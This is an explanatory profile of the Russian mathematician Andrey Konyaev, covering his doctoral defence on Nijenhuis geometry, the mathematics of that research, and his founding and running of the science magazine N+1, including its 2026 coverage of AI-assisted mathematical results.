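# Andrey Konyaev: mathematician at Moscow State University and founder of N+1

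## Who is Andrey Konyaev, and what are his training and degrees?

Andrey Yuryevich Konyaev (born 1984) is a Russian mathematician who works in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces using calculus. He teaches at the Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics (Mechmath) of Moscow State University. He is more widely known as the founder of N+1, a Russian online magazine on science and technology. Bird in Flight's *Magazine About Science is Launched in Russia* describes him as a former science editor of the news site Lenta.ru and the founder of Obrazovach, an educational community on the social network VKontakte.

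### Student and postgraduate years

Konyaev graduated from Mechmath's department of differential geometry in 2007, according to the decision Moscow State University's dissertation council issued after his doctoral defence (Moscow State University, 2025). He began postgraduate study at the faculty the same year. In 2011 he defended his first thesis, "Algebraic and geometric properties of systems obtained by the argument shift method", in the speciality of geometry and topology.

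Konyaev began publishing before he graduated. The earliest item in his entry on Math-Net.Ru, the Steklov Mathematical Institute's portal for Russian mathematics, is a three-page note from 2006 in the university's own journal about how flows of an incompressible liquid bend curves in a plane. None of the later titles in the entry is about liquids. By 2010 he had moved to the subject of his thesis, with a 34-page paper in *Matematicheskii Sbornik* on integrable systems on Lie algebras. An integrable system is a set of equations of motion with enough conserved quantities to be solved by explicit integration, and a Lie algebra is an algebraic structure that encodes continuous symmetries.

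The argument shift method is a way to find such conserved quantities. One starts with a function f that the symmetries leave unchanged, fixes an element a, replaces f(x) with f(x + λa), and expands the result in powers of the number λ. The coefficients are functions that commute, meaning that each stays constant along the motion that any of the others generates. When the method yields enough independent functions, the system is integrable.

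Konyaev published two more papers in 2011, one of them with A. V. Bolsinov, who later co-wrote half the papers behind his doctoral thesis. He was already speaking on the subject of that thesis in October 2011, the year of his first defence, when he gave a seminar talk on the Nijenhuis and Haantjes tensors. These are two expressions used to test whether a field of linear maps on a curved space can take a simple form in suitable coordinates. He was still speaking on his earlier interest, the argument shift method, in November 2014. The same entry lists 25 talks from October 2015 to the end of 2025, and 20 of their titles mention Nijenhuis.

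### Candidate and Doctor of Sciences

Konyaev's 2011 thesis made him a Candidate of Sciences, which despite its name is a completed degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD. Russia has two research degrees where most English-speaking countries have one. The second, the Doctor of Sciences, comes later, sometimes by decades, and requires another, larger thesis. Its closest foreign equivalent is the German habilitation. Many Russian scholars never earn it and remain Candidates throughout their careers.

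The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna has an English-language table of dissertations with 57 entries for 2023 to 2025 at the lower level, which it calls Doctor of Philosophy, and 20 at the higher, which it calls Doctor of Science. These are mostly physicists at a single institute, so the ratio may not hold for mathematicians in Moscow.

For both degrees, the thesis is judged by a dissertation council, a standing panel of specialists that covers a few neighbouring fields. Moscow State University runs its own councils under its own regulations and renews them by order, at the request of its faculties and other divisions. One such order, *On Extending the Work of the Dissertation Councils*, dates from 25 December 2025, six days after Konyaev's second defence.

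A council first decides whether to accept a thesis for defence. Official opponents, who are established specialists in the field, then read it and write reviews. The author circulates a printed summary, and anyone may read the full text in the university library or online. At the defence, the council members vote by secret ballot. A university commission then checks the thesis and the paperwork before the diploma can be issued.

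### The doctoral defence of 2025

Konyaev defended his second thesis, *Nijenhuis Geometry and Its Applications*, fourteen years after his first. It concerns operator fields that satisfy a particular condition on their first derivatives. An operator field assigns to each point of a curved space a linear map of the directions at that point to themselves. He prepared the thesis in the department where he teaches.

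The council accepted the thesis for defence on 26 September 2025. V. N. Chubarikov chaired the meeting, and 16 of the council's 23 members attended, according to the minutes (2025). The defence took place on 19 December. Konyaev (2025), in the summary of *Nijenhuis Geometry and Its Applications*, listed it for 16:45 in room 14-08 of the faculty.

The three official opponents all came from institutions outside the university:

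- Dmitri Orlov, a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, heads the department of algebraic geometry at the Steklov Mathematical Institute.
- Andrey Mironov, a corresponding member of the Academy, is acting director of the Sobolev Institute of Mathematics, which belongs to the Academy's Siberian Branch.
- Alexey Glutsyuk is a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, in a laboratory for the dynamics and stochastics of complex systems.

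The council said it chose the three official opponents because they were well-known specialists who had published work close to the topic in leading journals. Their written reviews, the only ones sent in, are the part of the procedure closest to an external examiner's report. One review opens with the equation that defines the subject and the branches of geometry it touches. Another goes back to the problem Albert Nijenhuis started from in the 1950s.

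Seventeen of the 23 council members voted, all in favour. Eight of the 17 were doctors of sciences in the speciality of the thesis.

The council's vote was unanimous, but few people in Moscow work on these questions, and the council's members knew Konyaev. V. A. Kibkalo, who signed the decision as the council's scientific secretary, had given two joint talks with him that autumn, the second eleven days before the defence. Orlov was both an opponent and a member of the council. None of this appears irregular, and it would be hard to avoid in a narrow field. Still, journals had already refereed the thesis's results, and that is better evidence for the thesis than the vote.

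The council counted 31 published works by Konyaev. Twenty were on the topic of his doctoral thesis, all in peer-reviewed journals that the council recognises for the purpose. It listed their lengths in printer's sheets, which come to about 510 pages in total at sixteen pages to the sheet. Seventeen of the 20 appeared in 2020 or later, within the last six years before the defence.

Konyaev wrote ten of the twenty papers with Bolsinov and V. S. Matveev, three with other co-authors and seven alone. Because a doctoral thesis has a single author, the council had to satisfy itself about who did what, and it declared that Konyaev had proved the statements of the thesis independently. Readers cannot confirm this from a list of joint papers. His contribution is easier to judge in the seven papers he wrote alone, which include the second part of the series "Nijenhuis geometry". He wrote the first and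 third parts with Bolsinov and Matveev.

A Russian applicant must also present the results to other specialists before the defence. Konyaev gave six talks between 10 September and 8 December 2025, some of them at conferences. On 29 September, three days after the council accepted the thesis, he gave a talk with the same title as the thesis at the seminar "Differential geometry and applications".

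### Which degree does he hold now?

The council voted to award Konyaev the degree of Doctor of Physical and Mathematical Sciences. The heading of its decision describes the thesis as one for the degree of candidate, but this is a clerical error. The text below the heading awards the doctorate, the title page of Konyaev's thesis summary also names the doctoral degree, and he had already been a Candidate for fourteen years.

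Moscow State University's *Extract from Protocol No. 4 of the Attestation Commission* (2026), dated 31 August 2026, records the next step, more than eight months later. The commission, under the academician M. P. Kirpichnikov, found that the thesis and the accompanying file met the university's criteria for a doctorate, and it asked the university's Academic Council to issue the diploma. The request does not show that the diploma was issued, so this report says only that the dissertation council voted to award the degree and the commission endorsed the result.

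Biographical notes that call Konyaev a Candidate of Sciences either predate the vote of December 2025 or have not been updated since. Math-Net.Ru's mobile entry, *Konyaev Andrei Yur'evich*, which bears the year 2026, still gives this lower degree. That was defensible until the commission's review at the end of August, but any later source that gives the lower degree is out of date.

### Post and seminars

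Konyaev is a docent in the department of differential geometry and its applications at Mechmath. Docent is the rank below professor in a Russian university, usually translated into English as associate professor. He held the post before his doctoral defence, and the vote did not by itself change it. Math-Net.Ru lists a second affiliation for him, the Moscow Center for Fundamental and Applied Mathematics.

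Math-Net.Ru lists 29 talks that Konyaev gave between April 2010 and December 2025, including 14 at the seminar "Modern geometry methods", seven at "Differential geometry and applications" and three at "Lie groups and invariant theory". The site does not list lecture courses or supervised students.

Some of these talks resemble a short course for colleagues. In the autumn of 2018 he gave three talks on the theory of Nijenhuis operators at "Modern geometry methods". The first covered regular points, near which the operator behaves uniformly, the second covered singular points, near which it does not, and the third covered algebraic operators and integrable systems. He gave the first on 10 October, less than two hours after speaking at "Lie groups and invariant theory".

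The list shows no talks in 2012 or 2013, the two years after his first defence, and none in 2019. Otherwise he spoke at least once every year from 2010. Ten of the 29 talks were in 2024 and 2025, when he was finishing his doctoral thesis.

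## What is his mathematical research about?

Konyaev works on Nijenhuis geometry, the study of operator fields that satisfy a particular differential equation. In the plane, with coordinates x and y, an operator field is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are functions of x and y. If its eigenvalues are real and different at every point, the matrix is diagonal in a basis of eigenvectors. These eigenvectors vary from point to point, and in three or more dimensions they may not line up with the grid of any coordinate system. Nijenhuis geometry began with the question of when such a coordinate system exists.

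### The torsion and two examples

Konyaev recounts the history in his doctoral thesis. The Italian mathematician A. Tonolo solved the three-dimensional case in 1941, but the war delayed publication by almost eight years. J. A. Schouten settled every dimension in 1951, with a test that needed an auxiliary metric, a rule for measuring lengths, built from L. The same year Albert Nijenhuis found a condition on L alone. It uses an expression now called the Nijenhuis torsion:

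N_L(u, v) = L²[u, v] + [Lu, Lv] − L[Lu, v] − L[u, Lv]

Here u and v are vector fields. A vector field puts an arrow at each point, and you can follow the arrows like a current. The bracket [u, v] measures how much the order of following u and v matters. If you follow u, then v, then u backwards, then v backwards, each for a short time t, the gap between start and finish is roughly t² times [u, v].

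Let ∂x and ∂y be the fields of unit arrows along the two axes. Their bracket is zero, since a step right and a step up lead to the same place in either order. In general, the bracket [u, v] is the derivative of v's components along u minus the derivative of u's components along v. For example, [y∂x, ∂y] = −∂x, because the x-component of y∂x increases as one moves upwards.

The diagonal matrix L = diag(x, y) multiplies ∂x by x and ∂y by y. All four brackets in N_L(∂x, ∂y) are zero, so the torsion is zero. Checking this one pair of fields is enough in the plane, because the derivatives of u and v cancel out of the formula.

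Now swap the entries, so that L = diag(y, x). The bracket [∂x, ∂y] is still zero, but the other three terms are not:

- [y∂x, x∂y] = y∂y − x∂x
- L[y∂x, ∂y] = L(−∂x) = −y∂x
- L[∂x, x∂y] = L(∂y) = x∂y

Subtracting the last two from the first gives N_L(∂x, ∂y) = (y − x)(∂x + ∂y), which is zero only on the line y = x. The same calculation for a general diagonal matrix diag(f, g) gives (f − g)(f_y ∂x + g_x ∂y), where the subscripts mean partial derivatives. Where f and g differ, the torsion vanishes exactly when each eigenvalue depends only on its own coordinate, f on x and g on y.

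The second example also shows that zero torsion is a stronger condition than the original question requires, since diag(y, x) is already diagonal. Johannes Haantjes found the exact condition in 1955. His tensor uses the formula for N_L, with N_L itself in place of the bracket: L²N_L(u, v) + N_L(Lu, Lv) − L N_L(Lu, v) − L N_L(u, Lv). When the eigenvalues are real and distinct, diagonal coordinates exist exactly when this tensor vanishes, as it always does in the plane. The Haantjes tensor appears again in the 2026 research.

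### Why these operators matter

A Nijenhuis operator is an operator field with zero torsion. The oldest well-known use is in complex geometry, where an operator field J with J² = −1 on a space of even dimension acts like multiplication by the imaginary unit at each point. By the Newlander–Nirenberg theorem of 1957, J comes from complex coordinates if and only if its torsion is zero.

Another use concerns the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, u_t = u_xxx + 3u·u_x. It belongs to an infinite sequence of equations whose motions commute. A single recursion operator generates the sequence: R = D² + 2u + u_x D⁻¹, where D means differentiation in x and D⁻¹ means integration. Applying R to u_x gives the right-hand side of the Korteweg–de Vries equation, and applying it again gives that of the next equation. In 1978 Franco Magri traced R to a pair of compatible Poisson brackets, which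 are rules that turn an energy function into equations of motion. Israel Gelfand, Irene Dorfman and Peter Olver then showed that R has zero torsion, using an infinite-dimensional version of the same formula.

Carl Jacobi solved hard problems in mechanics by finding coordinates in which the solution is a sum of functions, each of one coordinate. In the modern treatment of this method, called separation of variables, the separating coordinates are the eigenvalues of a Nijenhuis operator. Such operators also appear when two metrics share geodesics, or shortest paths. For instance, projecting a hemisphere from the centre of the sphere onto a plane turns great circles into straight lines. Comparing two such metrics always produces an operator field with zero torsion.

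In *Nijenhuis Geometry*, Bolsinov, Konyaev and Matveev (2019) offer a reason why the equation N_L = 0 appears in so many places. Few expressions built from L and its first derivatives keep their meaning under every change of coordinates, and the torsion N_L is essentially the only non-trivial one of its type. So when a geometric problem leads to differential equations whose coefficients depend on L, the condition for them to have solutions is often N_L = 0.

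### From argument shift to a programme

Konyaev came to these operators through Lie algebras. The argument shift method of his 2011 thesis produces functions that commute under two Poisson brackets. One bracket comes from the Lie algebra, and the other is the same bracket with its coefficients frozen at the fixed element a. An operator on a Lie algebra can also have zero torsion when the torsion is computed with the algebra's own bracket. Such an operator yields further brackets compatible with the original, as well as commuting functions.

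Either way, the difficulty is completeness, which means having enough independent functions. In 2020, Konyaev proved completeness for Vladimir Sokolov and Alexander Odesskii's family of operators on the Lie algebra of all n×n matrices. He included this result in his doctoral thesis, which also has a section linking it to argument shift.

Konyaev, Alexey Bolsinov of Loughborough University and Vladimir Matveev of the University of Jena began the larger project in 2017. By then Nijenhuis operators had many uses but no general theory. Most known examples were diagonal or had constant eigenvalues, and the classical papers did not study singular points. Konyaev compares this with Poisson geometry, where William Rowan Hamilton's bracket dates from the early nineteenth century but a full geometric theory came only in the second half of the twentieth. The three set out to describe the operators near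 typical and singular points, and to find out which operators the overall shape of a space allows.

### Normal forms

A normal form is the simplest shape that a change of coordinates can give an operator. The first tool for finding one is a splitting theorem. Near any point, a Nijenhuis operator splits into blocks, one for each real eigenvalue or complex-conjugate pair at that point. Each block depends only on its own group of coordinates, so mathematicians can study one block at a time.

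Near a typical point of the plane, *From quadratic integrals to Nijenhuis operators* (2026) lists three forms for operators that are not a multiple of the identity:

- With two distinct real eigenvalues, L is diag(φ(x), ψ(y)), as in the first example above.
- With a complex-conjugate pair, the eigenvalue φ + iψ is a complex-differentiable function of x + iy.
- With one repeated eigenvalue, L has rows (φ(y), 1) and (0, φ(y)), a Jordan block.

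In higher dimensions, the thesis gives forms for Jordan blocks of any size. It also gives a test for whether coordinates exist that make all the entries of L constant, which fills gaps in a proof G. Thompson published in 2002. Konyaev calls the classification of Nijenhuis operators with L² = 0 a hopeless problem.

At a singular point, the pattern of eigenvalues and blocks changes. One example is the operator with rows (−x, 1) and (−y, 0). Its eigenvalues solve t² + xt + y = 0, so they are real and distinct below the parabola y = x²/4 and complex above it. On the parabola, the eigenvalues coincide and the operator has a single Jordan block, so every point there is singular. Yet the same matrix, whose entries are all constant or linear, describes the operator on both sides. Bolsinov and colleagues proved that singularities of this kind are stable, meaning that a small higher-order disturbance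 that keeps the torsion zero can be undone by a change of coordinates.

The thesis extends this to every operator with exactly one Jordan block per eigenvalue, a condition called gl-regularity. If the operator's entries are analytic, meaning they can be written locally as convergent power series, it takes a similar "companion" form near any point, singular or not. In the plane, Konyaev and his co-authors reduced the singular cases to eight infinite families and two special forms.

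### Left-symmetric algebras and linearisation

The opposite extreme is a point where L equals a number times the identity matrix. At such a point, the linear terms of L define a left-symmetric algebra, which is a vector space with a multiplication for which (ab)c − a(bc) does not change when a and b trade places. A. Winterhalder showed in 1997 that these algebras correspond exactly to Nijenhuis operators whose entries are linear in the coordinates. For example, the operator diag(x, y) corresponds to the algebra with basis e₁, e₂ in which e₁e₁ = e₁, e₂e₂ = e₂ and the mixed products are zero.

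Konyaev (2019), in *Nijenhuis geometry II*, classified all real left-symmetric algebras of dimension two. In the defence documents, Moscow State University's council and the opponent Orlov give ten classes, two of them with a continuous parameter, while the opponent Mironov gives twelve. Twelve is correct, since Konyaev's tables list two families with a parameter and ten single algebras.

He then asked whether a change of coordinates can remove all the terms of L beyond the linear ones. This linearisation problem is modelled on one that Alan Weinstein posed for Poisson brackets. If it can be done for every Nijenhuis operator with a given linear part, the corresponding algebra is called non-degenerate. The algebra of diag(x, y) is non-degenerate, but several others are not, including the one with zero multiplication.

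The harder case was a family of operators with rows (0, x) and (0, αy), where whether linearisation always succeeds depends on the number α. For this family, the problem reduces to straightening out a vector field near a point where it vanishes, a question that goes back to Henri Poincaré. Linearisation can fail if α is zero, a whole number from 3 upwards, or one of the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For negative α, the result also depends on the kind of functions allowed. If they are merely smooth (differentiable any number of times), linearisation can fail for every negative α. If they are analytic, it can fail for every negative fraction but always succeeds for most negative irrational numbers.

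That left some irrational α that fractions approximate unusually well, which form a set of total length zero. Jean-Christophe Yoccoz had built counterexamples for general vector fields with such α, but these lacked the triangular form Konyaev needed. Konyaev settled these remaining cases, and so completed the two-dimensional problem, in a six-page paper, *On the Linearization of Certain Singularities of Nijenhuis Operators* (2025), which had appeared in a journal in 2024.

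### The four-dimensional sphere

The thesis also has results about whole spaces. Every sphere carries a Nijenhuis operator with non-constant real eigenvalues. Every Nijenhuis operator on the four-dimensional sphere has only real eigenvalues.

The argument starts from the fact that, wherever a Nijenhuis operator has no real eigenvalues, it determines complex coordinates in which it is complex-differentiable. A complex-differentiable function on a closed, bounded space must be constant, and a refinement of this idea shows that the non-real eigenvalues of a Nijenhuis operator on such a space are constant too. A constant non-real eigenvalue on the four-sphere would give either an operator field J with J² = −1 on the whole sphere or a continuous choice of a plane of directions at every point, and both are topologically impossible.

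### New integrable systems

The applications produce two kinds of integrable system, one of which is mechanical, with finitely many coordinates. From a gl-regular Nijenhuis operator and one of its conservation laws, Konyaev and his co-authors build a full set of commuting conserved quantities. Their construction includes the Benenti systems, a known class tied to metrics with shared geodesics. Mironov singled out the versions with a non-diagonalisable operator, which were new. The same chapter gives an algebraic procedure for finding every metric compatible with a given gl-regular operator in the shared-geodesics problem.

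The other kind consists of wave equations. Bolsinov, Konyaev and Matveev (2024), in *Research problems on relations between Nijenhuis geometry and integrable systems*, call them BKM systems, after their initials. One chooses the number n of unknown functions, a Nijenhuis operator of the kind in the parabola example, a polynomial and, for some types, one further number. Explicit formulas then give an equation with infinitely many conservation laws. When n = 1, the possible equations include the Korteweg–de Vries equation and the Camassa–Holm equation, another model of shallow water. When n is larger, they include several known systems of coupled waves. The construction is useful partly because it helps sort the many integrable equations that physicists and mathematicians have published, some of which look different but are the same equation in other coordinates.

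### Credit and criticism

In his summary, Konyaev estimates his share of each joint paper behind the thesis. He credits himself with 66 per cent of seven of the ten papers with Bolsinov and Matveev and 33 per cent of the other three, including the founding paper. These are an applicant's own figures, and shares of a proof cannot be measured precisely. The subject matter is a better guide to his contribution. The work on two-dimensional algebras and their linearisation is his, from papers he wrote alone, and the completeness result for matrices is also his. The theorem on the four-sphere comes from the joint founding paper, where he credits himself with key steps in the relevant section. The BKM systems are also joint work.

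All three opponents praised the thesis and none disputed a theorem. Glutsyuk wrote that the results of Konyaev and his co-authors had made the field flourish. His review is the most useful of the three, since it explains the arguments chapter by chapter and lists seven faults. Most concern presentation, such as a missing word, unnumbered tables and no early warning that "metric" includes metrics that are not positive. A more substantive one concerns a theorem in chapter 8 that describes all Nijenhuis operators compatible, in the shared-geodesics sense, with a flat metric. Konyaev stated it in one direction only, although the proof of the converse is implicit in the thesis.

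Mironov complained that the 352-page thesis was too long, and he thought Konyaev could have replaced some of the technical proofs in chapter 2 with references to his own papers. Orlov listed no faults. Much of his chapter-by-chapter account repeats the wording of Konyaev's summary, so it adds less as an independent reading. Orlov also credits the thesis with settling a conjecture of Evgeny Ferapontov and Maxim Pavlov, but in the summary Konyaev claims this only for one class of operators.

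### What remains open

The next step is the three-dimensional case, and younger mathematicians have taken up much of the work. *On three-dimensional gl-regular Nijenhuis operators* (Akpan and Manenti, 2026) proves a conjecture of Bolsinov's about one type of singular point. The conjecture gives an explicit matrix for operators whose determinant vanishes to second or higher order along a chosen axis. Mathematicians do not yet have a complete list of three-dimensional gl-regular operators like the one for the plane.

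Manenti and Scapucci (2026) studied linearisation in *On real-analytic non-degeneracy of left-symmetric algebras in dimension 3*. They considered the eight three-dimensional algebras whose operators have independent characteristic coefficients at almost every point. They removed the unwanted terms one degree at a time, then used a theorem of Michael Artin to replace the resulting formal power series with a convergent one. This showed that all eight algebras are non-degenerate in the analytic setting.

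In *Beltrami problem in dimension two* (2026), Dinmukhammed Akpan and Bolsinov described pairs of surface metrics that share geodesics, including near singular points, assuming everything is analytic. Their key step was to replace the operator in the original formulation with one that has zero torsion, which let them check their results against the earlier classification in the plane.

Konyaev has kept publishing since the defence. In *Duality of operator Frobenius algebras and solution of Eisenhart-Stäckel problem*, Bolsinov, Konyaev and Matveev (2026) return to a problem about mechanical systems with a full set of conserved quantities quadratic in the momenta. Paul Stäckel had constructed systems of this kind, and in 1934 Luther Eisenhart asked when all of them arise from Stäckel's construction. Ernest Kalnins and Willard Miller answered this for operators that are all diagonal in the same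 basis at each point. Bolsinov, Konyaev and Matveev require only that the operators commute, and they describe all the resulting systems.

In another 2026 paper, *Existence of Riemannian invariants for integrable systems of hydrodynamic type*, Bolsinov, Konyaev and Matveev returned to the question of 1951. They studied equations of the form u_t = K(u)u_x, where u is a list of n functions and K is an operator field. Such a system is much simpler in coordinates that make K diagonal, called Riemann invariants, but earlier theories had to assume that these exist. They proved that Riemann invariants must exist if K has n distinct real eigenvalues and the system has n independent commuting symmetries. They conjectured that the Haantjes tensor also vanishes in the wider gl-regular case, where K may have Jordan blocks.

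Five months later, Alessandro Arsie and Paolo Lorenzoni proved the conjecture in *Haantjes torsion and integrability* (2026). Akpan, Manenti and Scapucci all thank Bolsinov for his attention to their work, whereas Arsie and Lorenzoni reached the problem through their own long-running research on related structures.

Several problems remain open. The theory barely covers singular points that are neither gl-regular nor multiples of the identity. There is no classification of compatible Poisson brackets for systems like u_t = K(u)u_x when Jordan blocks occur. In three dimensions there is no full list of real left-symmetric algebras, and linearisation by smooth rather than analytic coordinate changes is unsolved even for the eight algebras that Manenti and Scapucci treated. No one knows whether the direct product of two non-degenerate algebras is always non-degenerate.

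## How did he come to found N+1, and how does it work?

Konyaev worked for six years at Lenta.ru, one of Russia's most popular news sites, and edited its science section. He later told M. V. Rybakova, a journalism student at Moscow State University, that the job had taught him which stories readers like and which they ignore. Rybakova interviewed him for her 2016 diploma thesis on new educational media.

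In 2014 Lenta.ru's owner dismissed its editor-in-chief, Galina Timchenko. She had got into trouble with the authorities, according to The Moscow Times' *Exiled From Russia, Timchenko Gives Journalism New Chance With Meduza* (2015), and moved to Latvia to start the news site Meduza. Most of Lenta.ru's newsroom left after her. If Konyaev left at the same time, his six years there began around 2008. This is an inference, but it is consistent with his having a new project running by July 2014.

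Several educational sites appeared in Russia over the following year, and Rybakova asked Konyaev why they had found readers. He said that people wanted such sites, perhaps because the world was becoming more complicated, and that the market was full of unemployed media specialists. Rybakova's explanation is more political. She says journalists with a sense of public duty turned to education as the space for free speech shrank.

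Others thought readers also had political reasons for following science news. Borislav Kozlovsky, science editor of the culture site Colta.ru, told the European Journalism Observatory in 2016 that science media played on "people's desire to bury their heads in the sand". An N+1 representative told ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university, that science news takes people's minds off personal problems, the financial crisis and politics.

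### Obrazovach

Konyaev started Obrazovach on VKontakte at the end of July 2014. The name echoes Lentach, Lenta.ru's account on the same network, and many of the first followers came from there. He told Rybakova that he and his colleagues had no particular model in mind. They had already run social media successfully at Lenta.ru, and they did the same for science news alone. The posts were as much jokes as news, and used memes and doctored photographs.

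Obrazovach grew fast, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. The news site TJournal counted more than 300,000 members in early December 2014, but Bird in Flight gave more than 200,000 followers when N+1 launched the following April. A year later, Rybakova found almost 349,000. By the time of the launch, the education ministry had shortlisted Obrazovach for its prize "For Commitment to Science".

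### The launch

N+1 opened on 15 April 2015, with Konyaev as editor-in-chief. The general director, Anna Krongauz, had worked at the internet company Yandex and the radio station Business FM before publishing the online magazine *Russkaya Zhizn* until it closed in 2013. Konyaev told TJournal that he had three full-time writers and a few part-timers. Two of the early contributors, Artem Efimov and Vasily Sychev, had worked at Lenta.ru. The bloggers included Asya Kazantseva, a popular-science writer, and Ilya Shchurov, a mathematician at the Higher School of Economics.

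The name refers to mathematical induction, a way of proving a statement for every whole number. You prove it for the first number, then show that if it holds for N, it must also hold for N+1. Konyaev said Vasily Esmanov, a co-founder of the publisher Look At Media, came up with the idea for the name while they were drinking beer.

He described the new site as a glossy magazine about science and looked to the American magazines *Inverse* and *Nautilus* for its design. He promised more than 20 texts a day in plain language, without simplifying the science. At first the site published fewer. Rybakova's counts for the four main sections from September to December 2015 add up to 1,526 items, or 13 to 17 a day, depending on whether the period includes December. On 30 November the site ran 14 news items.

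N+1 was a commercial project from the start. It planned to charge 400 to 1,500 roubles per thousand views for banners aimed at "young and educated people", and its founders forecast 2.5 million page views a month. With one paid banner on every page, that would have brought in between 1 and 3.75 million roubles a month (very roughly $20,000 to $70,000 at the time), which could pay for a small newsroom but not much more. Arzamas, a humanities site that opened the same year, had a private investor instead, according to Ivar Maksutov, co-founder of the publisher PostNauka.

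The traffic forecast was reasonable. Konyaev reported 900,000 unique users for March 2016, who viewed an average of 1.7 pages per visit. They could reach 2.5 million views by averaging only about 1.6 visits each that month.

Advertisers could also pay for whole projects. The state-backed Russian Venture Company sponsored a series of puzzles called "Do It Yourself". In one, readers had to help Cinderella separate ash, peas and lentils. In another, they had to design a Mars rover they could build at home, and the winner proposed sending a crowbar to Mars.

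### The difficulty index

Every text on N+1 carries a number from 0 to 10. The editors describe it on the site as their collective estimate of the intellectual effort the editor needed to write the piece. They do not claim to have a universal scale for comparing texts from different fields.

At the launch, Bird in Flight reported that the number would also reflect the effort a reader might need. A high number may therefore mean that the text is hard to read, or that the writer worked hard to explain a difficult subject clearly.

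The numbers match the difficulty for readers fairly well, at least within physics. Vladimir Korolev's May 2017 article about flat sheets of pasta that fold into shapes in water got 2.7. It needs no technical knowledge and includes a recipe. Ekaterina Rusakova's May 2018 article on why Stradivari violins sound as they do got 5.1. It compares the violins with singers' voices and uses the idea of formants, the frequency bands that give a vowel its character. Dmitry Trunin's report on the decay of the false vacuum, published the same month, got 9.5. The false vacuum is a state of the universe that looks stable but could in theory collapse into one of lower energy, and Trunin goes through a physicist's calculation of how fast this might happen.

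Rybakova wrote that the index cannot be objective because it is a collective estimate by the editors, and that a high number may scare some readers off while a low one may lead others to skip a text as too simple. N+1's disclaimer addresses the first objection but not the second. She also thought the index could help readers pick a level that suits them and gradually move up.

### From a research paper to a news item

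In 2016 Konyaev described a process much like that of any news desk. Editors monitor Russian and foreign publications, blogs and other sources, and choose a story. One of them writes it and asks an outside expert for comment if necessary. A second editor reads and publishes it. Meanwhile the writer drafts a looser paragraph for social networks.

One item Rybakova studied began as a NASA blog post of 16 November 2015 about growing flowers on the International Space Station. N+1's version appeared two days later. It opened by restating the headline more fully and linking to NASA, gave the details in two paragraphs and ended with background. On VKontakte, the story began "They've planted flowers on the ISS!" and said the crew would get a bouquet of zinnias for the New Year holidays.

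Longer articles start at an editorial meeting. A staff editor either writes the piece or finds an outside author, and is responsible for it either way. The art director then works out the pictures and layout. N+1 publishes blogs with very little editing.

News items have grown longer since 2015, when they ran to five paragraphs at most. The pasta story has eight and the violin story ten. The N+1 representative who spoke to ITMO News said the site's news items also explain why a result matters and what came before it. Rusakova's violin story does this well. She reports the Taiwanese researchers' finding that Stradivari's instruments resemble higher voices than older violins do. She then cites earlier blind tests in which experienced listeners more often preferred modern violins, and gives the researchers' objection that those tests may not have controlled for loudness.

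The same representative said that science news used to have little to do with new events. In 2015, a story about a whale that calls at a frequency no other whale uses spread on Russian social networks, though an American publication had first run it in 1980. N+1 tries to tie each item to a date, such as the date of a press release.

Occasionally the coverage leads to more research. N+1 wrote about a tenth-grade pupil who had found a new counterexample to a conjecture by Ludwig Danzer and Branko Grünbaum. The conjecture concerns how many points can fit in a space of a given dimension if every three must form an acute triangle. According to the representative, mathematicians who read the article discussed the pupil's work and found several more counterexamples.

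Konyaev told Rybakova that N+1 had no journalists, only people with degrees and broad knowledge, including former and working scientists, chemists, system administrators, sociologists and a tram driver. This was partly a pose, since Efimov had been a news editor at Lenta.ru and Konyaev himself had spent six years there. Rybakova thought N+1 worked just as Lenta.ru had, and titled her chapter on it "Lenta.ru about science".

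### Criticism of the early site

Rybakova complained mainly about the choice of subjects. The founders had promised to cover the humanities as well as the natural sciences, but she found few articles on history, literature or linguistics. By her count, space, technology and gadgets made up two-thirds of the items. Exceptions included Efimov's fortnightly column on Russian historians and historical texts, and an essay by Kirill Golovastikov on Svetlana Alexievich's Nobel Prize in Literature.

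She also found that the site lacked variety. In the months she studied, it published only one interview, with Matt Taylor, a scientist on the Rosetta comet mission. It made no video and relied on recordings of a volunteer lecture series run by Obrazovach. Most of the series was poorly filmed, but N+1 picked lectures with good picture and sound, and posted five of them in those months. Konyaev said he would like to make video but first had to find cheap and effective formats.

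The site's main menu in November 2026 suggests that the balance has shifted. It no longer lists gadgets, and now includes physics, zoology, genetics, mathematics, archaeology and neuroscience, along with podcasts and a section called "On Mice". Another section covers retracted papers under the title "Scientific Closures", a pun on the Russian word for discoveries, which also means "openings". History, literature and linguistics are still missing, so the shift does not appear to be towards the humanities.

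### Editors, readers and income since 2016

By May 2018 Konyaev had become N+1's publisher, and Ilya Ferapontov, who had co-founded the science desk of the state news agency RIA Novosti, had replaced him as editor-in-chief. N+1 had by then won the education ministry's prize for the best online project about science, for which Obrazovach had been shortlisted. It had also won a media award from the magazine *Snob* and first place among science and technology sites in the TechInMedia contest, both for 2015.

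In 2016 the European Journalism Observatory put N+1's readership at over a million unique users and called the site perhaps the fastest-growing of its kind in Russia. In May 2018 N+1 told advertisers that it had more than 1.5 million visitors a month.

N+1's readers seem to have changed very little. In 2016, 85 per cent were male and 83 per cent were aged 18 to 34. In 2018 the figures were 84.9 and 83.2 per cent. According to the ITMO News interview, too, about 85 per cent of readers were young men, mostly from big cities. The numbers are so close that N+1 may have kept reusing old ones.

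Social networks brought in 54 per cent of N+1's traffic in 2018. Facebook and Twitter together supplied 36 per cent of that share, or about a fifth of the total. Russia blocked both in March 2022, days after it invaded Ukraine, and Russians have since needed special software to open them. It did not block VKontakte, which was N+1's largest source of social traffic in 2018. N+1's pages now link to Telegram, VKontakte, Odnoklassniki and Twitter but not to Facebook, where it had more than 30,000 followers in 2016.

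The site still carries advertising and has a section for partner material. It now also asks readers to subscribe in a banner at the top of the page.

### Covering AI in mathematics in 2026

N+1 had long seen mathematics as one of its specialities, and the representative told ITMO News that few other outlets covered it. Some of the biggest stories it covered in 2026 were mathematical. On 20 July it reported that the number theorist Levent Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, with the AI model Claude. An article of 9 September covered OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused the company of using a model that drew on their ideas. The article's headline, "What's your proof?", is a line Russians know from the Schwarzenegger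 film *Red Heat*.

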